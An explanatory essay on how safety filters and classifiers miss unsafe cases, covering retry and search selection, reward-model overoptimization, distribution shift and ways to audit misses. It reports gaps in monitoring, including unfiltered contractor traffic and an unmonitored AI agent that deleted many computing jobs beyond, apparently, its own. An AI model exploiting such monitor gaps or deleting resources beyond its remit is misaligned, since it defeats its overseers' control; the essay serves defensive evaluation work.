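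Compression is another source of misses. The network that produces the latent is trained to predict what comes next, and may discard details that matter for safety. Suppose two scenes differ only in the position of a block, and a push is safe in one but causes a collision in the other. If both scenes have the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action must give the same output for both, so it either rejects the safe push or accepts the dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues point out that a better classifier can't fix this.

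Lutkus and colleagues (2025) showed that a certificate computed from the latent can protect the real system if it includes a safety margin proportional to the world model's prediction error. In earlier work, Mootz and colleagues found that the certificate also needs a second margin for the difference in safety between states that share a latent. Engineers need the true state to calculate either margin, but in practice they have only logged actions labelled safe or unsafe according to their outcomes.

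Mootz and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only these logs. They group similar latents and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 1,500 of 10,000 safe actions are in such cells, the overlap is 15%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse at least 15% of the safe actions to avoid every logged unsafe one. Wrong labels can make the overlap look lower than it is, because a cell whose only unsafe action is labelled "safe" appears to contain no unsafe actions.

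A navigation experiment compared three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on the world model's existing latent, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate network on the labels alone. The separate network had the lowest overlap. When all three filters were calibrated to the same limit on missed unsafe states, the separate network's filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

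The guarantee for these calibrated filters covers a single step. If the robot starts in a recoverable state and the backup controller works, the probability that the filter lets it leave the recoverable region on that step is at most δ, the chosen limit on misses. If δ is 5% and there are 20 independent unsafe proposals during a journey, the chance that the filter accepts at least one can be as high as 64%.

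## Why the miss rate rises after validation

A classifier that missed 5% of unsafe cases in a careful test can miss a much larger share in use. One possible reason is that the cases now include languages, formats or situations that weren't in the test set. Another is that the system around the classifier generates many candidates and acts on one that passes, which selects for unsafe candidates that the classifier misses. This can start as soon as an engineer adds a "try again" step, even if the users and the classifier stay the same.

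### Retrying until a draft passes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for something dangerous, and 90% of its draft answers are unsafe. A filter misses 5% of unsafe drafts and flags 1% of safe ones. Then 4.5% of all drafts are unsafe and pass (0.9 × 0.05), 9.9% are safe and pass (0.1 × 0.99), and the filter flags the remaining 85.6%.

If the chatbot declines to answer after one flagged draft, it delivers an unsafe answer 4.5% of the time. If it writes another draft instead, the filter has another chance to make a mistake. Let u be the probability that a draft is unsafe and passes, and s the probability that a draft passes at all, here 14.4%. The chatbot delivers an unsafe answer on draft k if the filter flagged the k − 1 drafts before it and draft k is unsafe and passes. That has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × u, and adding this up over N drafts gives

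P(unsafe answer) = (u / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

As the number of drafts grows without limit, this approaches u / s = 4.5 / 14.4, or 31%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for the chance that a system that samples many answers submits a correct one.

| Drafts allowed | Unsafe answer | Safe answer | No answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.9% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 18.4% | 73.3% |
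| 5 | 16.9% | 37.2% | 46.0% |
| 20 | 29.9% | 65.7% | 4.5% |
| No limit | 31% | 69% | 0% |

The filter is as accurate on the twentieth draft as on the first. But each retry turns some refusals into answers, and on this request nearly a third of the answers are unsafe. Retrying does little harm on ordinary requests. When only 1% of drafts are unsafe, retrying raises the chance of an unsafe answer from 0.050% to 0.051%.

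The formula assumes that the filter has the same 5% chance of missing each unsafe draft, but real filters tend to repeat their mistakes. In the extreme case, the filter would miss every unsafe draft on 5% of dangerous requests and none on the rest, and retrying would leave the overall figure at about 4.5%. So 31% is the worst case for an average miss rate of 5%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect with computer programs instead of dangerous answers. Language models wrote many solutions to each of a set of short programming problems. The researchers checked the solutions with each problem's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models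 compared, even when attempts cost nothing, and if the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero.

Programs that passed on later attempts were also more likely to be wrong, because the models had solved the easy problems early and mostly hard ones remained. Stroebl and colleagues' estimates for Llama 3.1 8B imply that 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 58% of those that pass on the third. A chatbot that redrafts its answers has the same problem, because most harmless requests get through on the first draft, and a disproportionate share of the requests it keeps retrying are dangerous.

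Later work found that choosing which problems to retry more often also requires an accurate checker. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested a method that gives more attempts to problems a related model has solved. On the hardest set, the method raised the share of solved problems from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but nearly vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong answers.

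Developers may also train their next model on the answers that passed the classifier, including its misses. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes large-scale sampling as a "probability amplifier", because with enough attempts, even solutions that rarely pass can end up in the data.

### Choosing the best plan that passes

A planner usually compares many candidate plans and picks the one that best serves its goal. Suppose a delivery robot generates 1,000 plans, 100 of them unsafe. With the same error rates as before, the classifier passes five unsafe plans and 891 safe ones. If the robot picked one of the passed plans at random, it would choose an unsafe one 0.56% of the time.

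Unsafe plans are often faster than safe ones because they cut a corner or pass too close to people. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of 100 unsafe plans, and the robot picks the fastest plan that remains. If the five missed plans are all faster than every safe plan, the robot is certain to carry out an unsafe one.

The danger grows with the number of plans. If each plan has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the classifier misses unsafe plans independently with probability m, and unsafe plans always score higher, the robot chooses an unsafe plan whenever at least one passes:

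P(unsafe choice) = 1 − (1 − 0.1m)^N

| Plans compared | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 0.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

Searching ten times as many plans cancels the benefit of cutting the classifier's miss rate to a tenth. Giving the planner a faster computer may therefore make the robot less safe, even if the classifier stays the same.

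Unsafe plans don't always score higher, and the risk is smaller where speed and safety are unrelated.

### Searching for a high score

Selection can be even stronger when a system optimises the classifier's own score. A chatbot might write 100 drafts and deliver the one with the lowest unsafe score, or a developer might train it to produce answers with low scores. Researchers have mostly studied this with reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score how good an answer is. Safety classifiers are likely to make similar errors because they are also imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, though the reward model experiments measured answer quality rather than miss rates.

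Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by letting a large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, had a language model write n answers to each prompt, and selected the answer that the smaller model scored highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the selected answers rose at first and then fell. The gain followed the formula

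R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted the scores well. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to raise its score, also produced a rise and a fall, but with a different formula.

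*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" only for the stage where a rising learned score makes the true result worse. That stage doesn't always occur. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly general conditions that, as n grows, the true quality changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare a decline to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model has often overrated the answer it scores highest.

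The effect can occur even with very accurate scorers. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained small networks to score a simulated robot arm's actions. At each step, a planner tried 256 variations on a plan from a controller that had learned by copying successful examples, and favoured those with high scores. On its own, the controller opened a drawer in all ten runs. When the planner searched hard using a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, the arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, even though that scorer was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, the highest of any they trained.

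The problem came from 55 pairs of clips that the human labeller could not tell apart. When the researchers put all the pairs in their true order, including these 55, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When they left the 55 out, it never opened the drawer, even when all the other pairs were in their true order. Close comparisons matter to a planner because most of its candidates are similar to one another. Another scorer was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value.

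These results seem to conflict with weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal errors on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation. The reason may be that Gao and colleagues took their training comparisons from the same language model whose answers they later selected, whereas Bakshi and Bose took theirs from earlier recordings. Search isn't always harmful, since it improved the result with every amount of training data tested on a task where the robot arm opened a window.

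A planner can exploit errors in its predictions as well as in its scores. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that use a learned world model. When the task was to move between two rooms, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving over the first 30 rounds. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less.

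A safety limit in such a planner can have the same errors. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a plan that meets a learned cost limit may still be dangerous, because the model may have predicted the cost wrongly or the limit may leave out a hazard.

### When the cases themselves change

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes three ways cases can change. In a label shift, only the proportion of unsafe cases changes, which affects precision but not the miss rate. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the right label for each case doesn't, and the miss rate rises if hard unsafe cases become more common. In a concept shift, the right label changes, for example because the operator bans something it used to allow.

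Accuracy and F1 are sometimes enough to work out a range for the miss rate when a test reports nothing else. In the test by Mo and colleagues with two held-back sources, Qwen3Guard-8B had an accuracy of 89.0% and an F1 of 91.3% on the familiar sources. On the new ones, its accuracy fell to 81.5% and its F1 to 36.9%. These last two figures mean that the unsafe cases it caught made up 5.4% of the new test set. ShieldGemma-9B caught unsafe cases making up 15.4% of the same set, so at least 15.4% of the set was unsafe, and Qwen3Guard-8B must have missed at least 64% of the unsafe cases. On the familiar sources, it missed at most about 16%, which would be the rate if all its errors were misses.

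The same calculation is less informative for Llama Guard 3 8B, whose miss rate on the new sources could have been anywhere from 4% to 38%.

When an agent uses software tools, a classifier has to judge records of actions instead of conversation, and Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all the unsafe records in *ATBench*. Specialised filters also struggle outside their own format. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG-4B was the strongest specialised filter on *ATBench* but did worse when it had to apply a written policy, while PolicyGuard-4B did well on a policy test but failed on *ATBench*. The UniGuard model, which is much smaller, was more consistent across the formats.

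New languages and subjects can reverse the ranking of classifiers. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports that the version with the best score on familiar data had the worst score on unfamiliar data. Changing the training settings made almost no difference to the score on unfamiliar data. Adding artificial crime-related messages, written in the style of the unfamiliar data, raised the score for the crime category by about 40 points.

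Extra text around a request can also change the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests this by giving a filter the same harmful question twice, once alone and once with documents retrieved by a search system. Because the question is identical, any change in the miss rate must come from the added text. An evaluator could test long conversations the same way, by placing the same unsafe request after two messages and again after fifty.

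The cases a classifier sees may change because a developer has replaced the model that writes them. Iyengar compared wrong programs from 17 language models on one set of programming problems. 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the passing programs was wrong when the model was weak. Both results can hold because weak models write far more wrong programs, while strong models make subtler mistakes. A filter validated on an old chatbot's answers may therefore miss a larger share of a new chatbot's unsafe answers.

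Some filters are small classifiers, called probes, that read a language model's internal states. Updating the model can change those states. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens when the developer updates the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. It counts a probe as damaged if its false alarm rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A sudden fall in false alarms can mean that the probe now passes almost everything, though an operator may mistake it for an improvement.

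For robots, the danger is that a failure classifier treats an unfamiliar state as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data had no examples of the car entering a particular danger zone. When the model had to predict such a drive, it produced images in which the car jumped out of the zone to a safe place. The failure classifier then judged the imagined safe place, so the filter did not intervene.

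In another test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. An ordinary learned filter reduced the failure rate only to 30%, partly because it overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions.

### Limiting retries and search

The simplest way to reduce this selection is to limit how many drafts the chatbot can try. Suppose all drafts for an ordinary request are safe and the filter's false alarms are independent. A chatbot that gives up after two flagged drafts would then refuse one ordinary request in 10,000. For the dangerous request described earlier, the same limit reduces the chance of an unsafe answer from 31% to 8.4%. Real false alarms tend to cluster on sensitive subjects, so the chatbot would refuse more harmless requests than this. The limit also has to include the user's repeated requests, or people could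 get around it by pressing "try again".

A limit on search is more restrictive. In the robot example, with a miss rate of 5%, the planner could compare only two plans if the chance of an unsafe choice had to stay below 1%. With a miss rate of 0.1%, it could compare 100. Khalaf and colleagues give a method for finding the best amount of selection, but it requires more labelling because it needs examples with both learned and true scores.

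Better search methods may help too. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) finds that when a checker scores an answer step by step, letting the search go back and revise earlier steps can reduce the build-up of the checker's errors. Tian and colleagues added a small network that infers actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. On the two-room task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

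Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The same change cut that share by a quarter on a set of difficult science questions.

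### Detecting unfamiliar cases

An operator can also send unfamiliar cases to a person or a safe fallback. Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict what would happen next and treated strong disagreement between them as a sign that a case was unfamiliar. With this addition, the robot arm's failure rate fell from 30% to 20%, but the filter intervened on 38% of actions instead of 7%, and the share of trials in which the robot ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

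Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, using only familiar data. This limits how often the filter wrongly flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar one, because the calibration data contained none. They also point out that predictions may be wrong in familiar situations, where the networks may all agree.

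Detection is especially weak against a planner. Tian and colleagues tried to tell failed plans from successful ones by how far the predicted outcome lay from the training data, and did no better than guessing. The planner had selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like success, so those outcomes lay about as close to the training data for failed plans as for successful ones.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the filter is wrong. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), such models found errors on datasets they had not seen, but they generally helped less as the filter became more accurate. The study measures the gain in accuracy, which could come from correcting false alarms without reducing misses.

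The best way to evaluate any detector of this kind is to count the dangers that remain after it has run. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for software that detects people in images. It sets the detector's threshold on familiar images, applies it unchanged to unfamiliar ones, and counts how many people the software finds in the images that the detector accepts.

### Reweighting old labels and collecting new ones

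If only the mix of cases has changed, an evaluator can reweight the old test set, as in the earlier example of openly worded and veiled messages. Each case's weight is the frequency of its type in current use divided by the frequency of that type in the test set.

Reweighting the test set works badly when cases that have since become common were rare in it. Suppose ten of 1,000 unsafe test messages were in a language that now accounts for half of all unsafe messages. Each of the ten gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 40. If the test set contained no messages in that language, there is nothing to reweight. Reweighting also doesn't help when the right labels have changed, because the old labels are then wrong.

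Fresh labels avoid these problems. They also let the operator reset the threshold, which can be enough when the scores have shifted but still separate safe from unsafe cases. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one at the same threshold. After he adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

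For a system that searches, the new labels should cover the candidates it considers. Bakshi and Bose took half of their 500 comparisons from the planner's own behaviour. When the planner searched hard, it then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs. It did so in 11 of 20 runs when all the comparisons came from earlier recordings. When they also penalised actions on which five scorers disagreed, it succeeded in all 10 runs. But retraining the scorer changes which plans the planner prefers, so one round of labelling may not be enough.

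They also used 100 comparisons of the planner's candidates to decide how hard it should search. When the simulator supplied the true order, the planner searched conservatively and the drawer opened in every run. When the comparisons came from the person who had labelled the scorer's training data, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. With comparisons from a different person, it opened in all ten.

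## Why missed cases go unnoticed in use, and how to find them

Reviewers who read only the cases a filter flags learn its precision but not its miss rate. To find the misses, the operator has to search the cases the filter passed or get information from another source, and each method depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with diseases that only an unpleasant examination, such as a biopsy, can confirm. Doctors order the biopsy mainly for patients who tested positive on an initial test. A study of patients who had a biopsy therefore leaves out most of the people whose disease the initial test missed, which makes that test look more sensitive than it is. Researchers call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes gave the standard correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection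 Bias* (1983).

Suppose the chatbot filter's reviewers read all 10,940 flagged messages and a random sample of 20,000 passed ones. They find one miss in the sample, about as many as they should expect. Pooling the two sets gives 951 unsafe messages, of which the filter passed one, so the miss rate appears to be 0.1% when it is really 5%. The false alarm rate appears to be 33% instead of 1%, because the reviewers read every false alarm but only about one in 49 of the correct passes.

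The correction is to scale up each group separately. One miss in 20,000 passed messages suggests about 49 in all 989,060, so the estimated miss rate is 49 / (950 + 49), or 4.9%. In general,

miss rate = P·u / (P·u + F·v)

where P and F are the numbers of passed and flagged cases, and u and v are the unsafe shares among those that people read. With so few misses the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had happened to find two, it would have been 9.4%.

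The formula assumes that the reviewers' choice of passed messages is unrelated to which ones are unsafe. It gives the wrong answer if they mostly open messages that somebody has complained about. If they open no passed messages, u is unknown and no correction is possible.

Counting flags doesn't reveal missed cases either. Suppose the filter handles a million messages a month, and the number of confirmed unsafe messages falls from 950 one month to 475 the next.

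| | Unsafe messages | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First month | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Second month, if people sent less harmful material | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| Second month, if the filter got worse | 1,000 | 475 | 525 | 52.5% |

In both versions of the second month, reviewers see 475 unsafe messages and about 9,990 false alarms. A steady number of flags isn't reassuring either, because new harm that the classifier misses doesn't add to it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes this point about the block rate, which operators can easily watch.

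### The gap in Anthropic's biology filters

A filter also raises no flags when it isn't running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes a case that lasted eleven months. In May 2025, the company began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with building biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

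About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic now thinks someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have been hired.

The cause was a single setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. If the logging had continued, someone might have noticed flagged messages that the system hadn't blocked. Instead there were no records of flags, just as there would have been if nobody had sent a harmful message.

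This was a gap in coverage, not misclassification. The classifiers did not judge these exchanges wrongly, because they did not judge them at all. No test of the classifiers, however large, would have found the problem. If c is the share of unsafe cases that reach a classifier and m is its miss rate, then the share of unsafe cases that get through is

(1 − c) + c·m

For the chatbot filter, m is 5%. If one unsafe message in ten arrived by a route with no filter, 14.5% of all unsafe messages would get through, and most of those would never have reached the filter.

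To find out whether the gap had caused harm, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

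Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. One of its reasons is that most of the conversations were short, whereas ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. This seems plausible, but Sonnet 5 was acting as a safety classifier here, with its own miss rate, and staff read only the transcripts it flagged.

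Anthropic could estimate Sonnet 5's miss rate from the red-teaming transcripts, since it presumably knows which exercises were about biological weapons and could calculate what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged. This would show how well Sonnet 5 recognises requests written by red-teamers, who may be more direct than somebody with a real plan. A random audit of the rest would be much weaker at this scale. If staff read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, there could still be up to about 40,000 harmful ones among 133 million, using the 95% upper bound.

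Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The August report changes February's risk rating from "very low" to "low" and says the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that they had found a route with no classifier on it, rather than a clever prompt.

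Searches made after the event can also have gaps in coverage. Anthropic (2026) describes one from a separate problem, in which models gained internet access during cybersecurity evaluations. The company's first search missed a set of transcripts, and staff noticed only in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those.

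The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is a sensible check, but a method that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Even if the four known incidents were typical of the rest, the exact 95% upper bound on the search's miss rate is 53%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Misses are easier to count when another source eventually shows the correct answer for every case. In 2021, Wong and colleagues used hospital records to test a model made by Epic, a supplier of medical record software. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

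The sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At these rates, for every 1,000 patients with sepsis, it would miss 670 and raise about 2,750 alerts, of which about 2,420 would be false.

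Staff could see the false alerts as they happened. The misses were harder to see because nobody receives a message saying that an alert failed to appear. But doctors diagnose sepsis from symptoms and laboratory results whether or not the software warns them, so the records also included patients who had developed sepsis without an alert. Somebody only had to compare the diagnoses with the alerts. (An alert may make doctors look harder for sepsis, so a little verification bias could remain.)

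Other tests of the same model gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes that version as trained on local data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but performance varied widely between institutions and many alerts were still false. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, and notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

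The operator of a chatbot filter usually has no such records, because nobody follows up with users to record whether the answers they received were dangerous.

### Auditing passed cases at random

The most direct way to estimate how many unsafe cases the classifier misses is to have people label a random sample of the cases it passed. This requires no assumption about what the misses look like, but it does assume that the sample covers every route into the system and that the annotators recognise the unsafe cases they read.

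Misses are hard to find mainly because they are rare. Suppose 40 of the chatbot filter's 50 misses are among the 40,000 messages it passed with scores near the threshold, and the other ten are scattered among the 949,060 it passed with low scores. Reviewers label 10,000 messages from each group.

| Passed messages | Number | Misses | Labelled | Misses found, typically | What the operator can conclude |
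|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Near the threshold | 40,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 10 | about 40 misses, give or take 11 |
| Low-scoring | 949,060 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | at most about 285 misses |

There is a 90% chance that the low-scoring sample contains no misses. If it contains none, the operator's best estimate is 40 misses in total, a miss rate of 4%. But by the rule of three, the unsafe share in that group could still be 3 in 10,000, which is about 285 misses (0.0003 × 949,060). Adding those to the 40 would make the miss rate 325 / (950 + 325), or 25%, which the operator still can't rule out after 20,000 labels.

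Skipping the low-scoring group would reduce labelling but leave out the filter's confident mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu found that missed unsafe items often receive confident "safe" verdicts, so the score is little help in finding them. Reviewers would have to label about 57,000 low-scoring messages without finding a miss to bring the upper limit for this group down from 285 to 50.

An audit can build up this evidence over time. If reviewers label 10,000 low-scoring passes every month and find no misses for a year, the upper limit falls to about 24 misses a month. This is an average for the year, so it would hardly show a failure that began in the last month. The operator should also look at recent results separately.

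An audit of 10,000 messages takes about 167 hours at one minute each, and twice that if two people label every message. It also requires staff to read private conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Operators therefore sample very little or use a model to screen messages first.

Anthropic does both when it monitors its own staff's use of its models. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. If ten harmful actions occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including any of them. About 350 harmful actions would have to occur for the sample to have an even chance of including at least one.

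Sampled cases can also be discarded before a person sees them. A second stage removes common false alarms, and researchers then review about 50 of the remaining records a week. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it discarded most of the true positives. That may be acceptable if it discards them at random, as thezvi says, because frequent misbehaviour would still show up, but if it always discards the same kind, the audit will never find it. An operator can check for this by having people read a random sample of what the second stage removes.

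### Planting known unsafe cases

Operators can also send unsafe messages of their own through the system, which is an easy way to discover that a filter isn't running. A working filter that misses 5% of unsafe messages would miss both of two unrelated test messages only once in 400 tries, on average. If both get through, the operator should suspect a fault in the system before attributing the result to chance.

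*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, recommends planting such cases regularly and treating the defence as compromised as soon as one gets through. That rule is too strict for a filter known to miss some cases. If the operator planted 20 messages a day, a filter with a 5% miss rate would set off the alarm on about two days in three while working normally. It makes more sense to react to several misses at once, or to any miss of a message the filter has always caught before.

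A planted message on the human feedback platforms would very probably have exposed Anthropic's gap within days. But somebody would have had to think of planting it there, and the February report had overlooked those platforms. The commentary suggests another check that could help with forgotten routes, in which a separate service records every incoming request and a program compares those records with what comes out. The operator could apply this to the filter by checking that every request has a verdict. Millions of requests without one would have been hard to miss.

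The commentary also recommends that logging continue when someone turns off blocking. In Anthropic's case, this would have left staff a record of flagged messages, as long as the classifiers kept running.

Planted cases are less useful for estimating the miss rate, because the result applies only to messages like the planted ones. In the earlier example of openly worded and veiled threats, an operator who planted only openly worded ones would report a miss rate of 2% instead of 5%.

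Somebody also has to keep writing new cases and exclude them from the training data. The operator has to remove planted cases from the usage statistics and make sure they don't trigger real actions, such as a payment or a report to the police.

### Comparing two detectors

If two filters check the same messages, the overlap between what they catch gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of those they catch the next time.

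Suppose reviewers confirm 900 unsafe messages among the first filter's flags and 800 among the second's, and 760 messages are on both lists. The first filter caught 760 of the second's 800, or 95%. If it caught the same share of all unsafe messages, its 900 are 95% of the total, so there are about 947. The two filters together found 900 + 800 − 760 = 940, which leaves about seven that both missed. The same estimate comes from a shorter formula:

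missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

Here this is 140 × 40 / 760, or 7.4.

The calculation assumes that a message missed by one filter is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Suppose there are also 53 veiled messages that neither filter can recognise. The true total is then 1,000, and both filters miss 60. But the counts of 900, 800 and 760 don't change, so the estimated number missed by both is still seven. The operator concludes that the first filter misses 5% of unsafe messages when it really misses 10%.

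A shared weakness is usually only partial. Let θ be the odds that the second filter misses a message the first missed, divided by the odds that it misses a message the first caught. The number of messages missed by both is then 7.4 × θ.

| θ | Missed by both | First filter's miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (unrelated misses) | 7 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 37 | 7.9% |
| 10 | 74 | 11.2% |
| 20 | 147 | 17.2% |

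The counts fit every row equally well, so the operator can't use them to determine which row is right. The usual standard error for the estimate of seven is only about three, but it is calculated on the assumption that θ = 1. For filters trained on similar data, θ is probably above 1, so the operator should read the estimate as a lower limit.

Two detectors of different kinds give a better estimate. One might analyse the text of messages while the other analyses account behaviour, such as opening many conversations and asking for one step of a process in each. A detector built to catch what the first one misses could push θ below 1, which would make the estimate too high.

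Most of the effort goes into checking the second detector's flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe messages, reviewers have to read about 9,900 harmless passed messages to find the 40 unsafe ones that only the second detector caught. About one in 250 of the messages they read is unsafe, a much higher rate than in a random audit of passed messages.

### Reports from users and incidents

Some misses are noticed because they cause visible trouble. In April 2026, an outside tip told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that this route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to the powerful Mythos Preview model without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

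In another incident in the same report, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agent's activity, and staff found out about it from the deletions. They believed the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but they had no record to check and could not confirm this.

Reports like these take little effort to collect and can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. But a miss is reported only if somebody notices the harm and wants to report it, which is more likely for some kinds of miss than others. Suppose 20 of the chatbot filter's 50 misses led to abusive answers that upset the user, and the other 30 gave people dangerous information they wanted. If users report 30% of the first kind and none of the second, the operator receives six reports, all about abuse. An operator who used these reports to decide what to fix would work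 on abuse and neglect the dangerous information.

The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to complain. Adding a "report" button might double the number of reports while the miss rate stays the same. Reports are therefore a poor measure of how common misses are, though they are a good source of new test cases.

### Watching for changes in the scores

An operator can compare the filter's current scores with its scores at the time of validation. This needs no labels, so a program can do it every hour, but it detects new misses only if they change the scores noticeably. If misses in the running example doubled from 50 to 100, the extra 50 would be among 989,060 passed messages, and no comparison of the overall scores would detect them. A harmless change, such as many students returning after a holiday, could change the scores much more. A shift in the scores is a good reason for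 an audit, but it doesn't show whether the miss rate has risen.

Sandoval and Topcu (August 2026) estimate whether each verdict is right by reading the internal state of a safety classifier that is itself a language model. That state may contain information about a message that the classifier's verdict doesn't use. They train two probes to estimate the probability that a verdict disagrees with the operator's written policy. One handles passes and the other handles flags, because a wrong pass misses something unsafe, while a wrong flag stops something safe. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

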